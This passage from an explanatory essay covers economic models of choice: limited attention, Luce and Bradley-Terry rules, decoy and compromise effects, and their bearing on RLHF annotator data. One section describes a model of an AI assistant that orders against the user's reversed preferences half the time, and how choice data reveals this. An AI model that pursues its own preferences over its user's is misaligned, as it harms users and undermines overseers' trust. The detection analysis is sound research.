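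No attention filter and ranking can produce this record, because she would have to choose both d and b from {b, d}. Removing d from {a, d, e} changes her choice from a to e, so she prefers a to d. She must therefore have overlooked a when she took d from {a, b, d}, and she would still take d if a were not there. Removing b from {b, e, f} changes her choice from e to f, so she prefers e to b. She must therefore have overlooked e when she took b from {b, d, e}, and she would still take b if e were not there. We can also use the general condition to find the problem without guessing which menu to examine. Her choices from {a, b, d} and {b, d, e} violate WARP, so she must prefer d to a or b to e, and we have just ruled out both.

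How hard it is to test a record depends on the form of these conditions. Some require one particular drink to beat at least one of several others, as in "a beats d or e". If all the conditions have this form, the bottom-up procedure for checking the strong axiom still works. We don't need to know which of d and e is worse than a, because either way a can't be at the bottom while both remain.

A condition such as "d beats a, or b beats e" is harder to use, because it does not tell us which drink to keep off the bottom. De Clippel and Rozen prove that testing limited attention on arbitrary records is *NP-hard*, so a method that was fast on every record would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Testing is still easy if, whenever two menus violate WARP, the record also includes the menu of options they share, because then only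 conditions with a single winning drink matter. In the example, a choice from {b, d} would have directly contradicted the choice from one of the larger menus.

### Attention that varies from day to day

An attention filter gives Mara the same consideration set every time she faces the same menu. It cannot explain why she takes tea on twenty-six days and coffee on four if the café offers only those two. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, let attention vary at random while the ranking stays fixed. Mara notices each drink a with its own probability γ(a), whatever else she notices and whatever else is on the menu. She takes the best drink she notices, or nothing if she notices none. She therefore takes a from menu S with probability

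γ(a) × ∏ (1 − γ(b)),

where the product covers every drink b in S that she prefers to a. In words, she has to notice a and overlook everything better.

Suppose Mara prefers tea to coffee, but each day she notices tea with probability 0.3 and, independently, coffee with probability 0.8. She takes tea on 30 percent of days. She takes coffee when she notices it and overlooks tea, which happens on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent of days. She takes nothing on the remaining 14 percent.

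If the café runs out of coffee, tea's share stays at 30 percent, but if it runs out of tea, coffee's share rises from 56 to 80 percent. We should expect this if she always takes tea when she notices it. If we only count her purchases when both are available, coffee looks like the favorite by almost two to one, and the formula that reward models use would put it about 0.6 points above tea.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice probabilities uniquely determine both the ranking and the attention probabilities. They also show that this is the only model of random choice in which removing one option has an asymmetric effect on the probability of choosing another, and the effect is the same in every menu. In Mara's case, removing tea multiplies the probability that she chooses coffee by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, no matter which other drinks are available.

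Horan (2018) points out in *Random consideration and choice* that, in practice, it may be difficult to observe when someone chooses nothing. The café's till records only sales. When both drinks are available, tea makes up 35 percent of sales and coffee 65 percent. If either drink runs out, the other makes up all sales, so the asymmetry that revealed Mara's ranking is no longer visible.

The assumption that people notice each option independently is also strong. When a search engine shows its results in a fixed order, someone who sees the third result has usually seen the first two. More recent work therefore tries to assume less about how people notice options.

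### Two weaker assumptions

In *A Random Attention Model*, Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) make one assumption, which they call monotonic attention. When an option is removed, the probability that Mara notices exactly a given set of the remaining options cannot fall. Attention filters and independent noticing both satisfy this assumption.

Under this assumption, if removing b makes Mara choose a less often, she prefers a to b. Removing b cannot reduce the probability of any consideration set that excludes b, so it can't make her choices of a from those sets rarer. If she still chooses a less often overall, some of her earlier choices of a must have come from sets that included b, which means she noticed both and chose a.

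They illustrate the rule with a shopper who prefers product C to A and A to B, but whose searches don't always show her all three. For 85 percent of her searches she uses an engine that lists B first, then A, then C, and shows up to three results on her laptop, two on her tablet and one on her phone. On the second engine, she sees A and C together if A is available, and otherwise only B. Her choices come out as follows:

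| Available | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| A, B | 85% | 15% | – |
| A, C | 15% | – | 85% |
| B, C | – | 30% | 70% |

When B disappears, A's share drops from 50 to 15 percent, so we can correctly infer that she prefers A to B. The drop happens mainly on her tablet, where the screen now has room for C. We can't infer anything about C from this rule. A more specific model, which gives every possible consideration set a fixed weight, fits all of these numbers perfectly. But because its account of attention is false, it implies that C is her least favorite product when it is actually her favorite.

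If we assume only monotonic attention, we learn nothing about preferences when no removal lowers any remaining option's share. Removing tea raised coffee's share and removing coffee left tea's share unchanged, so we can't say which drink Mara prefers under this assumption alone. We could infer that she prefers tea only because we assumed that she notices each drink independently. Removing an option also never lowers another's share in any *random utility model*, where the person notices every option but their ranking varies at random.

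A second approach treats options as competing for attention. In *Attention Overload*, Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026) assume that adding options to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be noticed. They cite eye-tracking research in which people given larger menus looked at more options in total but were less likely to look at any particular one.

Under this assumption, if Mara chooses *a* more often from a larger menu than from the pair {*a*, *b*}, she prefers *b* to *a*. If she preferred *a*, she would take it from the pair whenever she noticed it. She can't notice *a* more often on the larger menu, and she can't choose it without noticing it, so she could not choose it more often there.

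The shopper's attention satisfies this assumption too. She chooses A 50 percent of the time when all three products are available, but only 15 percent of the time when choosing between A and C, so she prefers C to A. We already know from monotonic attention that she prefers A to B. Using both assumptions, we can recover her full ranking (C, then A, then B) from one drop in A's share.

The two assumptions can also conflict. Suppose that from the full board Mara takes tea 40 percent of the time, and coffee and juice 30 percent each. When only two drinks are available, she takes tea 80 percent of the time against either of the others, and splits evenly between coffee and juice. Removing juice lowers coffee's share from 30 to 20 percent, so under monotonic attention she prefers coffee to juice. Removing coffee does the same to juice's share, so she also prefers juice to coffee, which contradicts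 the first preference. Under Attention Overload, the same choices imply that she prefers tea to both, without contradiction. Other records fit monotonic attention but contradict Attention Overload, so neither assumption is a weaker version of the other.

Which one to use depends on how people come to notice things in the setting at hand, and choices alone may not settle that. Some outside evidence suggests that these methods find real preferences. In a 2025 experiment on travel, Zexuan Wang and Dianzhuo Zhu found that, assuming monotonic attention, subjects' choices were compatible with the ranking the subjects reported but not with rankings that put an objectively worse option first. Using the same data, Cattaneo and colleagues tested a version of Attention Overload that lets people differ in their tastes and accounts for the order in which options appear. For each pair of options, its estimate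 of the share of people who prefer one to the other closely matched the subjects' reports.

### Other explanations of the same choices

Even when a model of limited attention fits someone's choices, inattention may not be the cause. With three options, the model fits every possible pattern of choice. With four, it fits 324 of the 864 possible patterns, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. Only one of the 864 follows a ranking with full attention. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that several theories that have nothing to do with attention allow exactly the same choices as special cases of the limited attention model.

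Take Mara's choice of coffee from the full board, and of tea once juice is gone. The theories give different accounts of what happened:

| Theory | What Mara does | What her switch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention, general form | Takes the best drink she notices | She noticed juice and prefers coffee to it |
| Shortlisting | Eliminates drinks by one criterion, then takes her favorite of the rest | Juice eliminated tea, and she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice |
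| Temptation | Balances what is good for her against the cost of resisting the most tempting drink | Juice is the most tempting |
| Conspicuous reference point | Judges all the drinks differently depending on which one stands out most | Juice stands out most |
| List | Goes down a list, comparing each drink with the winner so far | Coffee comes after juice on the list |

Each theory has a counterpart in terms of attention. In the counterpart of shortlisting, for example, Mara ranks drinks by how much effort they take to consider and skips the ones that take more. Even ordinary choice by a ranking has a version in which she overlooks some options.

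Carpentiere and Petralia emphasize the agreement between these accounts. For each theory, some preference fits both the theory and its attention version, so switching to the attention version need not change what we conclude about the person's tastes. But the accounts lead to different advice. If Mara overlooked tea on the full board, someone who wants to help her should point it out. If the sight of juice made tea too hard to choose, they should keep juice out of sight. Even if we knew her choices from every menu, we would need other evidence, such as where she looked, to decide which to do.

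Choices can still refute the theory of limited attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example of a shortlisting procedure that no attention filter can reproduce, because its first criterion is not transitive. But such a case requires at least four options.

### What feedback on one-off answers leaves out

All of these methods depend on seeing what someone does when an option is added or removed, so the same options have to appear on overlapping menus. Cattaneo and colleagues add that an option's name has to mean the same thing on every menu and that preferences have to stay stable. If a product's price changes, for example, the analyst has to treat the product as a new option.

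The comparisons that AI developers collect for RLHF rarely meet these conditions, because most answers appear in only one comparison. If we removed one of the two answers, there would be no choice left to observe. So if annotators sometimes overlook an answer, one-off comparisons can't reveal any preference without a further assumption about attention, no matter how many are collected. Developers usually assume that the annotator considered both answers. This is more plausible for two answers on a screen than for all the products on a supermarket shelf, but we can't check it from the comparisons alone.

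Cattaneo and colleagues offer a weaker assumption for pairs. Suppose the probability that an annotator notices only the first answer is at most 70 percent, and likewise for the second. If she picks one of them more than 70 percent of the time, she must sometimes have picked it after noticing both, so she prefers it. But we need her repeated judgments of the same pair to know how often she picks each answer. Asking many annotators to judge the pair once each would also give a percentage, but it would reveal a common preference only if they all rank the two answers the same way.

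Developers could collect overlapping menus on purpose by showing an annotator three answers to a prompt and later showing her two of them. Under the attention-filter model, this would reveal something only if removing an answer she had not picked changed her choice. Under the random-attention model, developers would have to repeat each menu enough times to estimate how often she picks each answer. Cattaneo and colleagues say their model is best suited to repeated observations of one person's choices, such as grocery scanner data and web advertising. Few annotators see the same prompt that often, and those who did might remember their earlier choices. It may be easier to measure attention directly, for example by recording how long each answer was on the annotator's screen.

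Even then, the theorems are about people who overlook whole options. An annotator comparing two long answers may look at both and still miss a factual error in the fifth paragraph of one. If she misses it every time, her choices can be consistent and still favor the answer she would reject if she saw the error.

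## The case that choices are noisy and shaped by the menu

Limited attention explains Mara's varying choices by what she notices each day. Another tradition assumes that she notices every drink but still chooses partly by chance. If she takes tea on twenty-six days and coffee on four, tea is worth more to her, and the four coffees show roughly how much more. If she always took tea, we would learn less, because coffee could be a close second or a distant one. Later work adds that the menu can also shift the odds, which makes it harder to tell how much of a choice reflects value.

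### The Luce rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for choices of this kind. Each option x has a positive weight w(x), and a person chooses it from menu S with probability

w(x) / ∑ w(y),

where the sum covers every option y in S. Suppose tea has weight 6 for Mara, coffee 3 and juice 1. From the full board she takes tea 60 percent of the time, coffee 30 percent and juice 10 percent. If juice runs out, she takes tea 67 percent of the time and coffee 33 percent.

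Tea is twice as popular as coffee on both menus. This illustrates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), the property that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. IIA follows from the rule because the two probabilities have the same denominator, so their ratio is w(x)/w(y) regardless of what else is on the menu. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, notes that the converse also holds. If every option has some chance of being chosen and IIA holds, the choices follow a Luce rule, and they determine the weights up to a common multiplier.

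For two options, this is the formula given earlier for reward models. If r(A) is the logarithm of A's weight, then

w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model's score is therefore the logarithm of a Luce weight, and Mara's tea scores about 0.7 points above her coffee.

The same probabilities can also arise if each day Mara adds a new random amount to every drink's score and takes the drink with the highest total. As Masatlioglu and Vu (2025) explain in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, this gives the Luce rule if the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. The scores fitted to her choices are therefore measured relative to the size of the noise. If Mara is in a hurry and the noise doubles, her fitted scores will be half as far apart, even though she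 likes the drinks as much as before.

### Red buses and blue buses

A commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. We would expect her to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses, because the new color gives her no reason to drive less. This changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. Under the Luce rule, however, all three options have the same weight, so she would drive only a third of the time. Masatlioglu and Vu trace the example to Gérard Debreu in 1960.

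Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use an invented drinks market with the same pattern. Half of customers' purchases are colas, and customers who want a cola almost always prefer Pepsi to Coke. Part of the market looks like this:

| Available | Pepsi | Coke | 7-Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi, Coke | 98% | 2% | – |
| Pepsi, 7-Up | 50% | – | 50% |
| Coke, 7-Up | – | 50% | 50% |
| All three | 49% | 1% | 50% |

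When Coke and 7-Up are the only options, they are equally popular, but when Pepsi is added, Coke's share is a fiftieth of 7-Up's. The choices between pairs alone refute the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, Pepsi should score 3.9 points above Coke, and Coke should tie with 7-Up. Pepsi should therefore beat 7-Up 98 percent of the time, but it wins only half the time.

The same thing could happen to a reward model. Suppose two answers to a prompt are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Nearly every judge will pick the one without the mistake, and the formula will turn their agreement into a large gap in score. But they may agree only because the comparison is easy, and the mistake may matter very little when either answer is compared with a third.

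Real choices also depart from the formula. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose KitKats over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time. The formula implies they would choose KitKats over fruit snacks about 88 percent of the time, but they did so only 61 percent of the time. This may be because a chocolate bar is harder to compare with fruit than with other chocolate, or because people differ in their preferences. Si finds that four groups with fixed rankings, including one of 58 percent who put KitKats first and fruit last, would produce exactly these numbers without any noise. In this experiment and another on judging images, differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did.

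### Random utility and regularity

Si's four groups are an example of a *random utility model*, in which each choice maximizes a utility function drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the menu. The draws can represent different people, or one person whose ranking changes from day to day. The Luce rule, with its Gumbel noise, is a special case. The commuter also fits the general model if her liking for one bus rises and falls with her liking for the other.

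In any random utility model, adding an option never raises another option's share, a property economists call *regularity*. If tea is Mara's favorite on a long menu one day, it would still be her favorite that day after removing other options. So she would take tea from the shorter menu on every day she takes it from the long one. Regularity is weaker than IIA. Adding the blue bus changes the ratio of car to red bus, which violates IIA, but it doesn't raise the share of either.

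With three options, choices from every menu determine how often the person has each ranking. For example, Mara ranks tea first, coffee second and juice last on exactly the days when she would take coffee over juice but would not take coffee from the full board. The share of these days is the probability that she takes coffee over juice minus the probability that she takes coffee from the full board.

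With four options this no longer works in general. Suppose Mara's ranking is tea, coffee, juice, water on half the days, and coffee, tea, water, juice on the other half. If we swap the last two places between the rankings, they become tea, coffee, water, juice and coffee, tea, juice, water, but her choice probabilities stay the same on every menu. We only see how she ranks juice against water when tea and coffee are both missing, and then we can't tell whether it is a tea day or a coffee day. Suleymanov cites a more encouraging result by Jeremy Fox and colleagues. In models where utility depends on an option's features, choices identify the distribution of the weights people put on those features, provided the features vary enough.

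Even an average ranking can be difficult to recover. If the noise treats all options alike, people choose the option with the higher utility more often. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, shows that without this condition, opposite rankings can produce the same choice probabilities when there are three or more options. Suppose 40 percent of people drive and 30 percent take each of two buses. With independent noise, the car has a higher utility than either bus. But if the buses are interchangeable, 60 percent of people would rather take a bus than drive.

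### Three ways a menu changes choices

Experimenters have concentrated on three menu effects. In all three, each of two options is better than the other in one respect, and a third option changes their relative popularity.

| Effect | The third option | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Closely resembles one of the two and is about as good | It takes most of its share from the one it resembles |
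| Attraction | Is worse than one of the two (the target) in every respect, or worse in one and equal in the other, but not worse than the other option | The target gains |
| Compromise | Is more extreme than one of the two, which becomes the middle option | The middle option gains |

The red bus and blue bus example illustrates the similarity effect, which Amos Tversky described in 1972. The effect violates IIA but not regularity, so a random utility model can account for it.

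The attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, is a more serious problem for these models. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, reproduced it with gambles. They randomly assigned people to two groups. One group chose between a 73 percent chance of $12 and a 28 percent chance of $33, and the other was also offered a 28 percent chance of $30. Hardly anyone chose the $30 gamble, which is clearly worse than the $33 one and is now called a decoy. But adding it raised the share who took the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 percent. This violates regularity, so no random utility model can explain it, however much people's tastes differ.

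Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect in 1989. In a later experiment by Simonson and Tversky, people split evenly between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one. When a different group could also choose a third camera, which was better still and much more expensive, 57 percent took the middle one and the rest split about equally between the other two. The middle camera went from being as popular as the cheap one to well over twice as popular, which violates IIA. Its share rose by only seven points, which is much weaker evidence against regularity.

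This seems to be typical. *Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac) combined 23 papers with 29,538 observations and found that all three effects reliably changed how popular one option was relative to another, but attraction and compromise only weakly raised an option's own share. An earlier meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995), similarly found that decoys violated IIA throughout but violated regularity only when they favored the higher-quality brand. The evidence against the Luce rule is therefore much stronger than the evidence against random utility in general.

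### How far the effects extend

Frederick and colleagues doubt that the attraction effect matters much outside the laboratory. When they showed the same chances of winning as shaded areas on a wheel, adding the decoy raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble only from 34 to 35 percent. Across their 38 studies, they found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that described the options only with numbers, but in none of the 27 that let people perceive at least one attribute directly, for instance by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph of a view. Sometimes the decoy seemed to put people off. The share choosing normal grape Kool-Aid fell from 53 to 39 percent when a watered-down version was added, though this could have been chance.

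In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 were reliably successful. Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that the failures were unsurprising, because a moldy orange won't sway people who care a lot about the difference between an apple and an orange, and a decoy can't work if people don't notice that another option beats it.

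More recent evidence is more favorable to the attraction effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people on six products, using methods registered in advance. They found a robust effect whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. Their main measure is the target's share of choices among people who chose either the target or its competitor. Since each product took a turn as the target, this share should average one half if the decoy had no influence. Because the measure tests relative popularity, the result is more direct evidence against IIA than against regularity.

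*Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026) reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects and found that the realism of the tests had improved but was still low. The most serious weakness was that people's choices often had no financial consequences. The attraction and compromise effects had the best support.

None of these experiments involved judging AI answers. The attraction effect may be weak there, because people read the answers in full and do not usually see them as a table of ratings. But developers sometimes ask a judge to rank several answers at once and then split the ranking into pairs for training. This assumes that she would have ranked any two answers, A and B, the same way if she had seen only those two. If the list also included a worse version of A, its presence may have led her to rank A higher.

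### When the menu changes the weights

Some economists explain menu effects by supposing that Mara's enjoyment of each feature is stable but the menu changes how much weight she gives it when she chooses. In *A Model of Relative Thinking* (2021), Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein assume that a feature gets less weight when it varies more across the menu, so a two-dollar difference looks small if prices run from $5 to $50. They also assume that the weight falls slowly enough that the full difference between a feature's best and worst values still counts for more when that difference is larger.

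Suppose Mara scores an iced tea at 8 for coldness and 2 for sweetness, and an orange juice at 5 for coldness and 6 for sweetness. The scores measure how much she enjoys each feature, so the juice is better by one point overall. Across the two drinks, coldness has a range of 3 and sweetness a range of 4. Suppose she also gives a feature less weight when its range is wider, with a weight of 1 for a range of 3, 0.8 for a range of 4, and 0.6 for a range of 6. The tea's advantage in coldness is then worth 3 × 1 = 3, and the juice's advantage in sweetness is worth 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so she takes the juice.

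The café now adds a worse iced tea that scores 7 for coldness and 0 for sweetness. The range of coldness is still 3, but the range of sweetness is now 6. The juice's advantage in sweetness shrinks to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, and Mara takes the better iced tea. She has shown an attraction effect and, according to the model, made a mistake, because she still enjoys the juice more.

Other models change the weights differently. Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl proposed in 2013 that people focus on the features that vary most, so a feature with a wider range gets more weight. The extra tea would then make Mara even keener on the juice. Hedgcock and Rao (2009) describe an explanation in which a feature gains weight when several options do well on it. Here that feature is coldness, so the better tea again becomes more attractive, but for a different reason. An analyst who wants to remove the menu's influence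 from Mara's choices has to know which model is right, because each implies a different correction.

### Learning menu effects from data

Another approach is to let the data determine how the options affect each other. In DeepHalo, the utility of option j on menu S is a sum:

u_j(S) = v_j + (a term for each other option) + (a term for each pair of other options) + …

The model applies the Luce rule to these utilities, using exp(u_j(S)) as the weight. The first term, v_j, is the base utility, and the others represent the menu's influence. A decoy adds a positive term to its target's utility, and a near-duplicate adds a negative one. The compromise effect requires a term that depends on both extreme options together. With every term included, the formula can fit any set of nonzero choice probabilities.

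Ten options would need 5,120 terms. Zhang and colleagues use a neural network to compute the terms from the options' features, which also lets the model handle new options. Each layer adds interactions among more options, so an analyst can limit these interactions to pairs or triples by using fewer layers.

On 81,086 records from a survey of how Londoners travel, a standard logit model, which is a Luce rule with weights based on features, gave the option people chose a typical probability of 42 percent. A neural network that ignored menu effects reached 51 percent, and DeepHalo, which models them, reached 53. Most of the improvement therefore came from treating the features more flexibly, and the menu terms added a little. On a set of hotel searches, the improvement was much smaller, and the menu terms accounted for about half of it.

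Choices do not determine how much of an option's utility is base utility and how much comes from menu terms, so we cannot find what a person really values by keeping the base utility and discarding the menu terms as distortion. Suppose we raise tea's base utility by one point, and also raise the term that tea's presence adds to every other drink by one point. Every drink's utility then rises by one on menus with tea and stays the same on menus without it, so no choice probabilities change. The shift can be any size, so tea's base utility could be anything, even if we know Mara's choice probabilities on every menu. The same kind of shift is possible for every other menu, which is why ten options have 5,120 terms but, as we counted earlier, only 4,097 free parameters.

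Zhang and colleagues report only quantities that the data determine, such as how much Pepsi's presence changes the gap between Coke and 7-Up. To interpret part of the fitted function as value, an analyst has to choose a reference point. The analyst could assume, for example, that people choose without distortion from pairs, or that each option's menu terms average to zero. Under the first assumption, 21 percent is the true popularity of the $33 gamble in the gamble experiment, and the rise to 37 percent is a distortion. But the choices would look the same if the decoy had helped people see a good gamble that they were underrating.

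The analyst also has to assume that the chooser learns nothing about the options from the menu. Srivastava and Schrater, in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, discuss a diner, invented by Luce and Howard Raiffa, who orders salmon when the choice is salmon or steak. When he learns that the restaurant also has frog legs, he orders steak. He had been afraid that a cheap restaurant would burn the steak, and he takes frog legs as a sign of a good chef. In Srivastava and Schrater's version, he finds salmon the better choice in 70 percent of cheap restaurants and steak in 70 percent of good ones, so he should switch once he thinks the restaurant is more likely to be good than cheap. A model that subtracted the effect of the frog legs would remove a sensible inference and restore his mistake about the chef.

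Choices sometimes identify the parts of a model but not what those parts mean. Masatlioglu and Vu study a person who takes the highest-ranked option with some fixed probability and otherwise follows a Luce rule. Her choices from pairs and triples uniquely determine that probability, the ranking and the Luce weights. They mainly interpret the ranking as coming from careful thought and the Luce rule from intuition. But they point out that the same formula describes someone who sometimes follows someone else's ranking, given as a recommendation, and otherwise makes up her own mind.

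### An AI agent that serves two sets of preferences

Suleymanov applies this idea to an AI agent that chooses on a person's behalf. In his *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent follows the person's Luce rule with probability α and its own Luce rule the rest of the time. If u and v are the two sets of weights, the agent chooses x from menu S with probability

α × u(x) / ∑ u(y) + (1 − α) × v(x) / ∑ v(y).

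*Alignment* is how similar v is to u, and *compliance* is α. An agent whose preferences are very different from u still makes the right choices if it always complies, but even a small drop in compliance could then be harmful. A perfectly aligned agent makes the same choices whether it complies or not.

Suppose Mara lets an assistant order her drinks. We observe both the assistant's choices and hers:

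| Available | Assistant: tea, coffee, juice | Mara: tea, coffee, juice |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| Tea, coffee | 7/15, 8/15, – | 3/5, 2/5, – |
| Tea, juice | 1/2, –, 1/2 | 3/4, –, 1/4 |
| Coffee, juice | –, 8/15, 7/15 | –, 2/3, 1/3 |

When the full menu is available, including juice, the assistant orders tea and coffee equally often and seems not to care which drink it orders. When juice is unavailable, it orders tea and coffee in a ratio of 7 to 8. This change in the ratio violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suleymanov proves that in his model, such violations occur only if the agent's preferences differ from the person's and the agent sometimes follows its own preferences and sometimes the person's.

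The size of the violation reveals α. Multiply the assistant's probability of tea on the full board by its probability of coffee on the shorter menu, then subtract the product with the drinks reversed:

1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.

This number would be zero under any single Luce rule. We then do the same calculation with one probability from the assistant and the other from Mara, in both possible ways, and the results add up to 2/45. Suleymanov shows that the first number is always α times the second, so the assistant follows Mara half the time.

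Subtracting Mara's half from the assistant's choices when all three drinks are available leaves 1/6 for tea, 1/3 for coffee and 1/2 for juice. The assistant's own weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, while Mara's are 3 to 2 to 1. Its ranking is the reverse of hers, and the two cancel out on this full menu.

If the assistant's choices had matched Mara's exactly, we couldn't have known whether it shared her preferences or was only complying. Suleymanov also considers the case where we see only the assistant's choices. Exchanging u with v and α with 1 − α gives the same formula, so no amount of data can show which preferences are whose. With four or more options and a violation of IIA, the choices almost always determine everything else. In one of his examples, the two sets of weights for four options are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, and the agent follows the first set three-quarters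 of the time. An analyst can recover both sets and the proportions, and so would know that the agent and the person disagree. But the person could have the first set and a mostly compliant agent, or the second set and an agent that usually ignores her. To know which set is the person's, the analyst would need some of her own choices or an assumption that the agent usually complies.

All of this depends on both sets of preferences following a Luce rule. An agent with a single goal will also violate IIA if it treats two similar options as near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses, and fitting the model could then wrongly suggest that it has two goals. When the person's choices are available, we can partly check for this, because under the model every violation must give the same value of α.

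The model also assumes that the agent faces each menu repeatedly. In Mara's case, the evidence is the difference between ordering tea 7 times in 15 and half the time. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after around 2,250 orders from each of the two menus. An AI agent can make that many choices in a test, but at one drink a day Mara would need about six years per menu. If an assistant books a different trip for every client, each menu comes up once, and the analyst has no choice probabilities to compare without linking the trips by features such as price and travel time.

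## The case for letting many people stand in for repetition

Mara would need six years to choose often enough from one menu, but a café with 500 customers a day could collect as many choices in a week. Econometricians usually observe many people once or a few times each, describe the options by features such as price, and assume that people face different menus for reasons unrelated to their tastes. They can then often estimate how tastes vary across a population, even if nobody faces the same situation twice.

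### What each assumption replaces

We replace Mara's repeated visits with a population, measuring what share of customers take tea rather than how often she does. We also describe options by features, such as price, so that the same options don't have to recur unchanged. The theorems about attention depend on taking an option off the menu, which a shop may never do, but prices change all the time. If tea becomes more expensive and coffee sales rise, we learn how customers trade one against the other, even though tea stayed on the menu.

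When Mara faces two menus, we can assume that her tastes were the same both times. When different customers face each menu, we need another reason to think that the two groups have the same tastes. If the café charges more for tea on cold days, when more people want it, high prices coincide with high sales and customers seem to like paying more. If the price depends only on what the supplier charges, the customers on high-price and low-price days have the same tastes on average, so the difference in sales is due to the price. Economists call this kind of price change *exogenous variation*. An experimenter can guarantee it by randomizing the prices, menus or frames.

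Even among thousands of customers, few may face exactly the same prices. The analyst therefore assumes that the share who choose tea changes smoothly with its price, so sales at $3.00 and $3.10 help estimate the share at $3.05. Using a wider range of prices brings in more customers but mixes less similar situations. Many analysts go further and fit a formula, such as a Luce rule with price as a feature. Every sale then helps estimate demand at every price, but an error in the formula can distort all the estimates.

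### Measuring inattention with prices

Price changes can reveal inattention as well as tastes. Suppose a café's customers usually order coffee, and tea is the only alternative. For a customer who considers both, only the difference in price matters, so adding ten cents to the price of coffee has the same effect as taking ten cents off tea. But suppose some customers order coffee without reading the board, and a higher coffee price makes more of them read it. Then raising the price of coffee also leads more customers to consider tea, which cutting the price of tea does not do.

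Let p be the price of coffee, μ(p) the share of customers who read the board, and T the share of those readers who choose tea. Tea's share of sales is μT, and coffee's is 1 − μT. Because T depends only on the difference in price, it rises by the same amount per dollar, T′, whether coffee gets more expensive or tea gets cheaper. The effects of a small price rise, per dollar, are

- coffee's price on tea's share: μT′ + μ′T
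- tea's price on coffee's share: μT′

With full attention, μ is always 1, so μ′ is zero and the two effects are equal. Otherwise they differ by μ′T. Dividing this difference by tea's share, μT, gives μ′/μ, the proportional change in attention per dollar.

For example, suppose 40 percent of customers read the board and half of them take tea, so tea has 20 percent of sales. A ten-cent cut in the price of tea raises its share among readers to 55 percent, and its share of sales to 22 percent. A ten-cent rise in the price of coffee also raises tea's share among readers to 55 percent, but it leads 44 percent of customers to read the board, so tea gets 24.2 percent of sales. Since 24.2 is 1.1 times 22, we can infer from sales alone that attention rose by a tenth.

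We can't yet infer how many customers were reading the board. If 80 percent had been reading it and a quarter of them had taken tea, a rise in attention to 88 percent would produce the same sales. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) solves this by assuming that everyone looks at the alternatives once the usual option becomes expensive enough. Adding up the proportional changes in attention between the current price and that higher price then gives the current level of attention. If attention follows a standard S-shaped curve, two prices for the usual option are enough.

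Their method also covers longer menus, where each option has its own chance of being noticed, depending on its price. With ten options there are 45 possible asymmetries but only ten unknown rates at which attention changes, so the data can contradict the model. This matters because asymmetry can have other causes. For example, customers who resent a price rise more than they welcome an equal discount would also react more to the price of coffee, even if they always read the whole board.

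Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who each made 50 choices among goods from the university bookstore. For each choice, a computer offered a random selection from ten goods at random prices, and was more likely to include a good when its price was higher. A standard model that assumed the students always saw all ten goods underestimated their dislike of high prices by more than two-thirds. From the same purchases, the new method closely estimated both that dislike and how much a higher price raised a good's chance of appearing.

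They then studied Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people. In their sample of 79,286 people, 94 percent kept the previous year's plan. Some may have liked it, some may have wanted to avoid the trouble of learning a new one, and some may never have looked at the alternatives. People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of other plans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl estimate from asymmetries like this that only 15 percent of people considered any alternative. In a model that assumes everyone considers all the plans, getting used to a new plan would have to be as bad as losing $1,224 to explain why so many stayed. Allowing for inattention reduces this figure to $287.

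The two models give different predictions for a policy that would automatically move people to the cheapest plan while letting them opt out. With full attention, everyone would return to their old plan, but with the estimated inattention, about 95 percent would stay in the new one. If the policy moved only people who would save more than the cost of adjusting, it would affect about a quarter of people and benefit them by an average of $479. To calculate this benefit, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had to choose which features of a plan to count, and they chose its total cost, protection against risk and quality rating.

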